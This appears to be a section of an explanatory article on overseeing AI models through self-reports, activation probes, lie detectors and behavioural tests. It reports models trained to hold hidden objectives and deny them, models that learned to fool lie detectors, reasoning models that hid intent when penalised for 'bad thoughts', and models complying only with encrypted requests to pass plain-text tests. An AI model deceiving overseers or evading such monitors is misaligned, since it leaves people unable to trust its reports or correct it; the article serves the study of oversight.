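A sceptic could say that all three methods teach models to produce the kind of confession that graders expect. Models without this training already make false confessions. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions about its aims to the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. It falsely confessed on four, including one where it said it had a hidden objective.

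Researchers put the same questions to an ordinary model and to a version trained to have a hidden objective. The trained version admitted to having one on only three of the 11 questions where a truthful answer required it, and the ordinary model gave the same answer to two of those three. The trained version also said, falsely, that it secretly wanted to take over the world. Both models said they had a "hidden objective" but denied having a "secret objective".

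In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested whether training gives models special knowledge of themselves. Their benchmark has nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour, such as whether a change to the prompt would change its answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a short misleading statement wouldn't change their answer to a school mathematics problem, but it changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten.

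The benchmark measures skill as a model's score minus the score of a simple rule that ignores the individual question. If a model's answer changes in only 5% of cases, always predicting "no change" scores 0.95, so a model that also scores 0.95 has a skill of zero. The 18 models tested had some skill but made systematic mistakes.

Reinforcement learning on questions of this kind improved the overall skill of three open models. But after this training, a Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. The evidence is mixed, because in another pair, each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did on one kind of question. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the gains may not come from special access to the model's own decisions.

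This doesn't matter for some kinds of oversight. If an outside model can predict the behaviour as well as the monitored model can, an overseer can use the outside model's prediction instead, which has the advantage of not being shaped by the monitored model's training.

The best reply to the sceptic is a further experiment by Li, Phuong and Tan. They chose very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. They then trained one version of the model to call that answer false, which was correct, and another to call it true, which was wrong but matched what the model apparently believed.

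Both versions practised the same wording, but only the second became much more likely to reveal hidden aims. If the training had taught only a style of confession, both should have improved about equally. So whether a model's report matches its apparent belief seems to matter, at least for information it can read in its prompt.

Overseers need to test any self-report training method on innocent models as well as guilty ones. Self-report fine-tuning passed that test on its four tasks, while introspection adapters did badly. Barak and colleagues also propose checking whether a model's confessions are more accurate for its own answers than for another model's. They haven't run this comparison, but it would help show whether the model uses information beyond the transcript.

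The training may also change the model's ordinary behaviour, as the drop in obedience after self-report fine-tuning shows. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by confining honest reporting to an adapter that is off during normal use.

### Combining two checks

An overseer who doesn't fully trust a model's answers could add a probe. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes. In this invented example, the model's answers miss 20% of harmful requests, and the overseer investigates a request if either check flags it:

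| Probe | Missed by the probe alone | Missed by both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 30% | 6% |
| Same mistakes, plus some of its own | 30% | 20% |
| More accurate, but the same mistakes | 20% | 20% |
| Less accurate, but independent mistakes | 50% | 10% |

In the first row, the probe misses 30% of the 20% of harmful requests that the model's answers miss, so 6% get past both checks. In the second, both checks follow the same decision to refuse, so the probe misses every request that the answers miss and adds nothing. The last two rows show why independence matters as much as accuracy, since the probe that misses half of all harmful requests is more useful here than the one that misses a fifth.

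Independence also reduces false alarms if the overseer investigates only requests that both checks flag. Suppose the probe in the first row and the model's answers each flag 5% of harmless requests. If their false alarms are independent too, both will flag 56% of harmful requests and 0.25% of harmless ones. With one harmful request in 1,000, 18% of the investigated requests would be harmful, compared with 1.6% if the overseer used the model's answers alone. If both the hits and the false alarms overlapped completely, 1.4% of the investigated requests would be harmful.

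The model's answers and the probe are unlikely to be completely independent, because both depend on the same activations. Both may also partly follow the model's tendency to refuse. Mishra and colleagues found this for the probes that clearly beat refusal at matched false-alarm rates, and Zhao and colleagues found it for stated verdicts.

Labelled requests make it easy to measure how often both checks miss the same harmful request. For 200 harmful requests, the expected number missed by both is 12 in the first row of the table and 40 in the second. The test set should include jailbreaks, since attackers look for requests that both checks miss.

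### Asking, probing and observing

| Method | Cost | Access needed | How training can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | A short reply for each question | Ordinary use of the model, or fine-tuning access to train better reports | It can reward reassuring answers directly |
| Probing | Very little per request, but each new model needs labelled examples | Activations | The model may learn to evade the probe |
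| Observing behaviour | Many test runs and someone to grade them | Ordinary use of the model | It can improve behaviour in tests and leave it unchanged elsewhere |

Probing takes especially little extra compute when the model is already processing the request, because the model computes the activations anyway. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a harm detector from the internal features of several layers. It outperformed the best open guard models on several benchmarks with 250 times fewer trained parameters.

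Probes meant to detect truth can still learn properties that usually accompany it instead. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested probes with prompts that separated truth from these properties. In one test, a scoring rule rewarded false answers, which made them more likely than true ones. Reliance on such properties may explain why many probes missed false statements by models playing a character.

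Cooney and colleagues compared four lie detectors, first on models that prompts had told to lie, then on 13 models that they had trained to conceal something. One of the trained models treated every user as a woman when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so guessing scores 0.5:

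| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on its answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using its answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, a separate model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours this detector because Cooney and colleagues had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The probe on the reply still had an AUROC of 0.75, so part of its problem was a badly placed cut-off. The best of the three detectors in the table combined asking with probing by reading the activations when the model answered a question about lying.

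None of these models had been trained against the detectors. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that a model trained on data labeled by a lie detector may become more honest, or may keep lying and learn to fool the detector. According to *Avoiding AI Deception*, honesty was more likely when the detector caught a large share of lies, when the model trained on replies it hadn't written itself, and when training kept it close to the original model.

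Training can similarly defeat monitoring of a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* reports that penalising models for "bad thoughts" in their written reasoning left most misbehaviour in place and taught them to hide their intent. Tests of behaviour alone can also fail. The models that complied only with encrypted requests would have passed any test written in plain text.

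### How much weight an answer can bear

Asking a model is useful because it takes little effort, works on closed models, and can provide details that a probe score can't. An auditor can also check an admission. For example, if the answer is that the model plays down fire risks, the auditor can ask it about fire safety and look at the replies. For this purpose, it may not matter whether the admission came from introspection or a guess.

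The main argument against relying on asking the model is that its denials can be uninformative. The original GPT-4.1 denied having a hidden aim whether or not it had one, so its denials gave no evidence either way. A model may also answer every question honestly without mentioning a problem nobody thought to ask about.

A lie detector only partly solves this problem because, as Anthropic notes, a model can conceal a lot without saying anything false. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) argues that monitoring a model only from the outside has structural limits, and that methods using its internal representations are more promising. Zeng and colleagues warn that an unreliable self-report can be worse than no self-report.

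Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors, and the distinction applies equally well to self-reports. The weak hope is that the detectors will be useful alongside other auditing tools. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims, such as a 95% probability that a model doesn't believe it has a particular goal. Cooney and colleagues consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well beyond what current methods can do.

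A last invented example shows what the strong hope requires. An auditor is 80% sure a model has no hidden aim, and a check then finds nothing. If the check catches 80% of models with such an aim and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the auditor can be 95% sure. If it catches 40% and wrongly flags 10%, a balanced accuracy of 0.65, the auditor can be only 86% sure. Both figures assume the check works as well on this model as on the ones used to test it. That assumption is hard to justify if training has rewarded the model for passing such checks.
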